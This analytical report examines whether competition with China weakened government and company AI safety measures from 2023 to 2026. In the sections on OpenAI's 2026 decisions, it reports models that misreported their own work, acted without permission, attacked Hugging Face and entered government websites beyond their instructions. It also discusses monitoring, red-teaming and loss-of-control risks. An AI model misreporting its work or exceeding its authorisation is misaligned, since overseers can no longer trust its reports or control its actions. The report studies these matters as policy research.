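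The framework is not a clear case of race pressure reducing a safety margin. In Bot Mutiny's account, the government didn't mention a foreign rival when it gave its reasons. The framework may also have increased the margin by adding up to 30 days of review.

### How security framing can increase safety

The White House's AI framework gives the government 30 days with a product before customers can buy it, which governments do not normally get. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes the framework as a shift for an administration that had favoured light regulation to help American companies compete with China. Fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks brought about this shift after years of ordinary argument about regulation had failed to. Earlier that summer, the Commerce Department had used export controls, which exist to protect national security, to make Anthropic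 suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes. Ordinary rule-making could not have moved that fast, whether or not the suspension was wise.

Security agencies have expertise that other regulators lack. In his letter, Budd praises the National Security Agency's knowledge of cybersecurity even while asking for CAISI's work to remain public. Secret tests are also harder for developers to prepare for. Publishing exactly how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and the coalition that wanted the framework released accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of it.

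Secrecy does not always make people careless. American weapons laboratories did much of their work on one-point safety in secret. But one-point safety did not reduce readiness, and commanders resisted coded locks, which might have reduced it. Security agencies may therefore be good at preventing theft and misuse of AI but reluctant to accept a long delay that would let a rival catch up.

Governments could also frame the danger of AI itself as a national-security threat. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that this should be easier than it was for climate change, because several AI companies have acknowledged that their products could threaten humanity, and a halt to development would directly affect far fewer people than a rapid end to fossil fuels. If leaders in both countries came to see uncontrolled AI as the main threat, they could take extraordinary measures such as shared inspections or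 a joint pause.

Such measures would have their own dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether Sears's approach would safeguard humanity or globalise power. An authority able to stop dangerous AI everywhere might be hard to hold to account, and it could dismiss objections to its risk estimates as threats to everyone's survival. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes that critics of securitization associate it with secrecy and greater executive power even when the threat isn't military. Exceptional measures may still escape open debate when their purpose is to protect humanity instead of one nation.

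### What would show that debate was closed

Studies of speeches and documents can show how officials justified a decision but not what caused it, because different causes could produce identical public texts. Officials may have restricted debate because they came to believe that a rival threatened the country. They may have wanted secrecy for another reason and cited the threat as the justification most likely to succeed. Or new intelligence about the rival may have led to both the speeches and the secrecy.

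*The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* (E-International Relations) explains that the theory treats security as a speech act and does not require the threat to be objectively real. This suits a study of how people come to accept a threat. But judging whether a framing made a country less safe also requires measuring the threat, since secrecy about a real vulnerability may be justified.

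Better evidence would come from comparing what people could do before and after the change. Four findings together would make a strong case that national-security framing had closed a debate about safety:

- Officials restricted something that had been open, such as test results that an agency used to publish.
- The restriction covered information relevant to the danger, and not just customer names or trade secrets.
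- Internal records from before the decision show that officials restricted it because of the rival.
- Someone with a serious objection could no longer reach the people who made the decision.

To show that closing the debate increased the accepted risk, researchers would also have to find a decision that probably would have gone differently if the objection had been heard, such as a release that officials approved without knowing about a failed test.

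The reported order to CAISI could satisfy the first condition if documents confirmed it. The framework doesn't satisfy the first, because it was new and had never been public, but it may satisfy the second. The available records don't establish the third or fourth. Officials might have consulted critics privately. The lawsuit, the coalition letter and the published investigations of the Hugging Face attack also show that people outside government were still arguing about AI safety. Internal comments on drafts of the framework would be more informative than any speech about China, because they would show who raised concerns about loss of control and how officials answered.

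## Government retreat from AI safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the US government ordered AI developers to report their safety tests, but the White House's 2026 testing framework is voluntary. In between, American, British and European officials dropped, renamed or postponed safety measures, often while talking about competition. Determining whether race pressure caused a particular change requires identifying what duty or test disappeared and whether officials would have removed it without a foreign rival.

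### What governments had promised by the end of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), invoked a defence production law to make companies report on any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. (For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³.) Companies had to tell the government about:

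- their training plans and how they protected the training process
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and how they kept them secure
- the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, including tests of whether it could help make biological weapons or copy itself.

The order counted a model as potentially dangerous if it could escape human control through deception. But its reporting requirements only gave officials information, so a company could report a failed test and release the model anyway. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 but never completed the detailed regulation it proposed that September.

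Biden's order also called on the United States to lead in AI, while promising to promote safety with other countries, "including our competitors". At that point, the government still added a safety duty even though it wanted to stay ahead.

Two days later, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or on purpose, and agreed to work on safety tests and a shared understanding of the risks. The declaration set no deadlines or penalties and did not specify any test that a model had to pass.

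Britain also set up what ministers told the UK Parliament was the world's first AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own that week. The 2023 baseline was therefore one compulsory reporting scheme, two institutes that could test models before release only if developers cooperated, and a declaration that no government could clearly break.

### The American reversal of January 2025

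President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register (2025). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with sustaining America's "global AI dominance". The federal duty to report safety tests ended. No comparable federal measure replaced it for more than 16 months, and the one that followed was voluntary.

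Order 14179 does not mention China. Its two main reasons for the change are to remove barriers to innovation and to develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order for much the same reasons, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

The repeal also can't have been a reaction to the success of DeepSeek's R1, which came out the day Trump revoked the order and didn't shake stock markets until a week later. Fear of China could have strengthened the case for repeal, since "dominance" implies a rival, but a party that objected to the order on principle had enough reason to revoke it anyway.

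### The Paris summit

The third international AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris in February 2025. Vice President Vance told delegates that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). The law firm Mintz lists four priorities from the speech in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025): making American technology the world standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and helping workers benefit from growth. CyberScoop (2025) interpreted the American position as putting innovation and competition with China ahead of safety.

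Business Standard reports that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the summit's statement. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. British officials objected that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security, and neither objection is an argument for weaker safety rules.

The statement was not binding, so the refusals did not remove any duty. Its text, published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, calls for AI to be safe and ethical but gives much more attention to open models, development and the digital divide. The countries that signed had therefore also shifted their attention away from the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley. France, the host, used the summit to attract investment in data centres, so the desire for economic growth explains at least some of that shift.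 The Associated Press (2025) described a three-way rift, with the United States favouring a hands-off approach, Europe tightening its rules and China expanding AI through state-backed companies.

### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as an end to using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

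Both institutes continued to test models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for risks involving cybersecurity and biological or chemical weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the American government and the British institute to test the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before launch. The British institute has also funded research on keeping advanced AI under control.

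China influenced the work CAISI took on more than the work it dropped. Lutnick asked CAISI to oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies and to assess foreign AI systems, which led to its studies of DeepSeek. Britain seems to have renamed its institute more because of domestic priorities than because of China, and perhaps also to get along with Washington.

Britain made a more substantial change when it delayed legislation. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In 2025 its government put off the bill, and newspapers reported that ministers were reluctant to diverge from the Trump administration. If those reports are right, Britain was accommodating an ally that was itself racing, so the delay was at most an indirect effect of competition with China.

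### The AI Action Plan and the campaign against state laws

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It called for officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risks, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal money. But it also called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and for tests of whether frontier models threatened national security. Although the plan described AI development as a race, it ended few precautions against catastrophe, partly because Trump had already revoked the main one.

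By then, US states were passing their own AI rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump signed another executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It opens with the aim of American "dominance across many domains", and in it Trump accuses Biden of having tried to "paralyze this industry". The order presents state regulation as an obstacle in a race with adversaries and sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

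Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The law concerns unfair decisions in areas such as jobs and loans, so striking it down would not remove a test for catastrophic risk. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and companies must comply until a court or Congress intervenes.

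Fear of China was one explicit reason for the campaign against state laws. The administration also argued that these laws would hold back economic growth. Companies that operate nationally prefer one set of rules to fifty, and AI investors had committed more than $100 million to a political group that opposed strict state regulation.

### The European Union's delays

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or running critical infrastructure, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates. The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It had already decided in February 2025 to withdraw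 a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

The postponement would leave people with less protection against faulty or unfair systems for over a year. It did not change the duties most relevant to a shared catastrophe, which since August 2025 have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control.

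European officials worried about falling behind both the United States and China, but they mainly cited cost, growth and missing standards. Large European companies had asked for a pause, and the US government had repeatedly attacked the EU's rules. The EU also has few leading AI companies. A general desire for competitiveness explains the EU's delays better than fear that China would reach a dangerous technology first.

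### State laws that restored lost duties

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, brought back much of what Biden's order had required. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

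New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, goes furthest by requiring annual independent audits starting in 2028.

In 2026, companies covered by state AI safety laws face requirements that are in some ways stronger than those in Biden's 2023 executive order. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans, whereas the order had them report to officials in private. But state governments have less access to intelligence than the federal government does, and the federal campaign against state laws could still succeed.

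The passage of these three state laws suggests that race pressure does not make safety laws politically impossible. Legislators in all three states hear the same warnings about China as members of Congress, and California has more to lose than any other state if its AI companies fall behind. However, state officials are not responsible for national defence, which may make them less concerned about a foreign rival.

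### From 90 days to 30

In the spring of 2026, the Trump administration began to add its own federal precaution. In April, the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in the chiefs of Wall Street banks to warn them about Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Officials then drafted the order creating the voluntary testing framework.

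Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, report that Trump cancelled the signing of an AI executive order on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a revised order 12 days later. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the final version gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

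This is the clearest example in the period of race pressure weakening a safety measure. Trump objected to a precaution, cited China as his reason, and then approved a weaker version. But there are other explanations. Some people told Nextgov/FCW that several technology executives could not attend the signing ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Companies had also complained about overregulation, and the lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some in the industry wanted only 14 days. Trump did not say publicly which parts of the draft he disliked, so the cut from 90 days to 30 may have been a concession to companies rather than a response to China.

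The longer window would probably not have reduced the American lead by much. If Chinese models are four to nine months behind, as most measurements suggest, a 90-day wait before each release would use up between a third and three quarters of the gap between released models, and a 30-day wait between a ninth and a quarter. But the government's examination could overlap with the company's own tests, and the company could continue developing its next model in the meantime, so the American lead in development would shrink much less than the lead in released models.

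### What the June 2026 order added

Under the final text of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the voluntary scheme covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
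|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Information, including test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| What brings a model into the scheme | Mainly computing power used in training | Skill at cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Included in the definition of a dangerous model | Not mentioned |

Neither order is stronger in every respect. Officials can learn more by testing a model than by reading the developer's account of it. But the 2026 scheme would not cover a model that deceived its overseers unless it was also skilled at hacking, and a developer could decline to take part. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the administration added a "super intelligence" order and an industry accord in September, while Vance again preferred cooperation to regulation.

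### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after the government disclaimed any power to license models, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company had to disable both models for every customer.

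The government did not publish the directive. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to send private letters stopping chip sales to China, but had never issued such a broad order about an AI model. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days, while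 Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to approved customers at the administration's request. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the resulting system de facto licensing.

Three weeks earlier, Trump had said he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead. His administration then took a leading company's best models away from all its customers, which indicates that the government had not simply abandoned safety for speed.

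Rivalry may nevertheless have been part of the reason. The directive restricted foreigners' access to the models, and officials could have feared that foreign hackers would use them against American networks. Just Security mentions another suspicion, that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Whatever the motive, restricting foreigners' access does little to prevent a developer from losing control of its model.

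### Whether China loosened its own rules

China's published rules became stricter overall after the American reversal. If the two countries were pushing each other to lower their standards, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, China should have relaxed its rules.

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. Companies must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The final version is softer than the April draft, which would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate. Providers must now take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The final version also exempts systems that developers do not offer to the public. These concessions came before Biden's order and long before Trump's. The regulation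 gives development and security equal importance.

China also began requiring companies to label AI-generated content in September 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but gives little detail on how this will be done. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, also from September 2025, discusses the danger of people losing control of AI, but companies do not have to follow it.

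The Chinese government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a comprehensive AI law, but its 2025 plan did not. This change does look like a retreat, though it did not remove any existing test, and Chinese officials may have preferred narrower rules that they could change quickly.

These documents do not show that China is more careful about catastrophe. The compulsory rules mostly concern political content, fraud and social order, and they exempt unreleased systems, where automated AI research might first go wrong. Officials could also enforce the rules leniently to help Chinese companies, which the texts would not reveal. But Chinese companies had to pass a government check before launching a public chatbot throughout the period when American companies did not, so American politicians are wrong to call China unregulated when they argue that safety rules would handicap their own companies.

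### How much of the record race pressure explains

| Change | What was lost | China as a stated reason | Other motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US revocation, January 2025 | Compulsory reports on training, security and red-teaming | Not named | Ideology, growth |
| Refusals in Paris, February 2025 | No duty | For the US, in part | Growth and ideology (US), national security (UK) |
| Renaming of the institutes, 2025 | Work on bias; few tests of severe risks | For new American work | Ideology, relations with Washington |
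| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Parts of voluntary guidance | Yes | Growth, ideology |
| Federal campaign against state laws | Nothing yet at the frontier | Yes, as a race with adversaries | Growth, industry lobbying |
| EU delays, 2025 | Earlier protection from high-risk uses | Only as part of general competitiveness | Missing standards, cost, lobbying, pressure from Washington |
| Shorter access window, June 2026 | 60 days of voluntary access | Yes | Industry lobbying |

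Officials mentioned China most when the precautions involved were voluntary or not directly about catastrophe, but they did not mention it when they removed the only mandatory federal requirement that covered loss of control.

A mention of China is also weak evidence that fear of China drove a decision, because officials who want fewer rules for other reasons have good cause to mention it too. Suppose an observer starts with a one-in-three chance that this fear was the real reason. If officials cite China 90% of the time when it was and 60% of the time when it wasn't, a mention raises the chance only to 43%, while an omission lowers it to 11%. With these invented but plausible numbers, the omission of China from Order 14179 is stronger evidence than the title of the Action Plan.

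Race pressure therefore probably explains only a small part of the safety duties that governments gave up between 2023 and 2026. It plausibly explains the shorter access window, and it contributed to the campaign against state laws. It may also have discouraged officials from replacing the reporting duty once it had gone. The drafts of the June 2026 order, and the comments on them from officials and companies between 21 May and 2 June, would show whether anyone calculated how 90 days would affect the lead over China, or whether officials simply agreed to companies' requests for less scrutiny.

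## Testing time and release decisions at AI companies

The American government competes with China in AI mainly through private companies, which train the models, test them and decide when to release them. If those companies cut their tests short, the country takes on more risk even though no official decided that it should. Companies also cite competition with China when they lobby. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws and pointed to DeepSeek as a sign that America's lead was narrowing.

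### How long developers test

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It says it spent six months making the model safer. Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the independent evaluator METR had access to an early version for about three weeks. METR said it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time with simple supporting software, and expected that more effort would have revealed stronger abilities.

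In April 2025 the Financial Times cited eight anonymous people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said that staff and outside groups were getting days for work that had once taken months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. The year before, employees had told the Washington Post that OpenAI squeezed the final safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, with the launch date already set. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

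| Model | What the figure covers | Length | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Safety work before release | 6 months | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Final safety tests | 1 week | Anonymous employees |
| o3, 2025 | METR's access before release | About 3 weeks | METR |
| o3, 2025 | Some testers' time for safety checks | Under a week | Anonymous testers |

These figures measure different things. Six months covers everything OpenAI did to make GPT-4 safer, including further training, while METR's three weeks cover only one outside group's testing of o3. A fair comparison would use the same measure for every model, such as the number of days testers had with the final version, which developers rarely publish. The anonymous sources may also have been the most worried people at the company. But accounts from two newspapers, published a year apart, agree, and METR's signed statement at least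 confirms that outside testers worked quickly.

OpenAI said in its defence that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible, but one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a hidden fault, with the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months and an 11% chance within a week. If automation made them five times as fast, their chance of finding it within a week would rise to 44%.

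Safety testing depends on access as well as time. Former OpenAI staff complained to the Financial Times that the company often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. In August 2025, METR could read GPT-5's reasoning and ask OpenAI about the model's training, but OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

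### Models released before their safety reports

In 2025, AI companies released several models and tools before publishing safety reports on them. OpenAI launched its deep research tool on 2 February and published the safety report 23 days later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short safety document about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety document six weeks later. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

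A developer that publishes its report late may still have run the tests on time. Google described its first release as experimental, and OpenAI initially offered deep research only to its highest-paying subscribers. Still, people were using these products before any outsider could check what the developer had tested, so a critic who found a gap in the testing could no longer delay the release.

### What developers may do if a rival is less careful

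Most leading developers have written policies that describe which dangers would make them add safeguards or stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the things these policies usually include. Several of the policies also account for the possibility that a rival takes fewer precautions.

| Policy | What a rival's conduct could change |
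|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No such clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguard requirements, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Restrictions on development, in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state's reckless scaling |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Required safeguards, if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
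| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whether Anthropic would delay its own development |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether the company adopts its own protocols |

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. This doesn't contradict the 2025 clause, since the charter concerns a careful rival and the clause a careless one. But the charter would have OpenAI leave the race, whereas the clause lets it keep competing with weaker safeguards.

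Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

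Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy more fundamentally. The first version committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still provides for a delay if Anthropic is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Leaders in the race models behave in roughly the same way. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. The earlier example of a cautious and a reckless laboratory shows why this argument should be taken seriously.

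Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework argued that some precautions do society little good unless every developer takes them. For instance, securing one company's model weights achieves less if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another company.

### How a lower standard spreads

Suppose a careless developer releases a system with an 8% chance of causing a disaster, while two careful companies are each at 1%. The first careful company has a clause that lets it relax its safeguards as long as its risk is at most half that of the rival it cites, so it lets its risk rise to 4%. The second ignores the careless developer but competes with the first company, so it goes to 2% under the same rule, and each can still truthfully claim to be more careful than its rival.

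If the systems fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 9.8% to 13.4%. If both companies had matched the careless developer, it would have risen to 22.1%. A requirement to stay "more protective" therefore limits the increase in risk but does not prevent it.

Anthropic's 2024 policy justified lower safeguards on the grounds that the company would then add little to the danger. This holds for some kinds of misuse, since refusing to help a criminal with a weapon prevents little if the careless developer's model already offers the same help. The argument fails for loss of control, because each poorly controlled system is a separate source of danger. Applied strictly, OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out relaxing safeguards against loss of control.

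A matching clause might also discourage recklessness. A developer gains less from dropping a precaution if it expects its rivals to do the same, much as a shop gains less from a price cut that its competitors have promised to match. This would deter only a developer that wants an advantage over those particular companies. It would hardly deter one that doesn't believe in the danger.

Such clauses could spread lower standards from one country to another. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If the best Chinese ones stay four to nine months behind, a dangerous American system could have a Chinese counterpart without safeguards within a year. OpenAI would then often have grounds to invoke its clause, though whether it did would depend on how strictly it applied its own conditions. California's law would not prevent this, because it lets a developer change its published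 safety plan if it explains why.

Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing on common minimum standards. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards and to press for international ones on when development should slow or stop. Felstead lists a joint pause when a model crosses a safety threshold as one useful form of cooperation, but warns that companies may avoid cooperating for fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output.

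### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

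OpenAI had already slowed development in August, after its models attacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that the first Astra model might reach the highest danger level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run paused for longer. It also expanded its automated monitoring of models in training because the monitoring had not covered every run that used tools.

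OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with a fixed supply of computing power would lose about a sixth of it on monitored runs, since every 100 units of work need another 20 for monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) compares this to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster. A rival that skips the monitoring can do about 20% more of that work with the same chips. OpenAI accepted this disadvantage, although in the race models a disadvantage like this leads competitors to cut safety.

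These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition always overrides safety concerns, though OpenAI's reasons were mixed. Customers don't want a model that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so the faults were bad for business as well as dangerous. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale after OpenAI shelved the model, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay lasted weeks and OpenAI kept its place in the market.

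Both decisions also came amid political scrutiny. TechSpot noted that the August slowdown came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the September decision came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It also came a week after OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models because its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites. Other company leaders were calling for a slowdown too, which made rivals less likely to exploit the delay.

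Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The same leaders could have approved the model if a rival had been about to overtake them. In November OpenAI expanded outsiders' role in checking its work, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, with set procedures for disputes and publication.

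An earlier case shows how little one company's restraint can achieve. Anthropic had a version of its Claude model ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### Domestic competitors or China

Most of the evidence on testing and release dates points to pressure from American competitors. The Financial Times' sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter tests, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as rivals. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on many benchmarks, Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside the company, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. This evidence shows that OpenAI was watching its American rivals, but it doesn't prove that the company skipped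 a particular test.

The best candidate for an effect of Chinese competition is DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025, but it doesn't seem to have reduced testing of OpenAI's next model, o3-mini. Altman had announced on 17 January that outside safety testers had finished with o3-mini and that it would ship in about two weeks, and it came out on 31 January. R1 may have hastened later products. After its release, Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

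In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks from AI. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe, and the specialists gave them a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The study's definition covers both companies and states, so the figure doesn't show which kind of race worried the specialists.

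American rules that applied equally to OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would remove much of the pressure seen in these cases. A company that wanted weaker rules could still cite competition with China. On the record so far, companies have used that argument more in lobbying than in deciding how long to test their models.

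## Whether shared alarm about AI has slowed the present race

In September 2026 the heads of America's four leading AI companies called for slower development, and two weeks later President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Neither event required anyone to give anything up. Restraint that outsiders can check would take at least one of four forms:

- slower development, in which a developer trains or improves a model later than it could have
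- a delayed deployment, in which it holds back a finished system
- a verified limit, which rivals accept and can each confirm that the other is keeping
- a working channel, with people on duty in both countries and agreed rules about what they must report.

A company can slow down or delay a release alone. A verified limit or a channel needs both governments.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

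No leading developer announced a pause. In May, Google said that its next model, Gemini, was in training. Musk registered xAI in the same month as the letter and launched it in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and OpenAI was still extending GPT-4.

Some developers thought a pause would achieve nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still holds that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A developer who believed this had no reason to pause even without a rival, so the letter's failure is weak evidence of race pressure.

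### Official contacts between Washington and Beijing

| Date | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI risks |
| May 2024 | Geneva | One round of talks, with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirmed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety |
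| September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that people must take part in major military decisions |

The Lima statement required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It did not provide for inspections or affect how fast anyone developed AI. The talks then lapsed until the Beijing summit. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that reviving the talks served American interests because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

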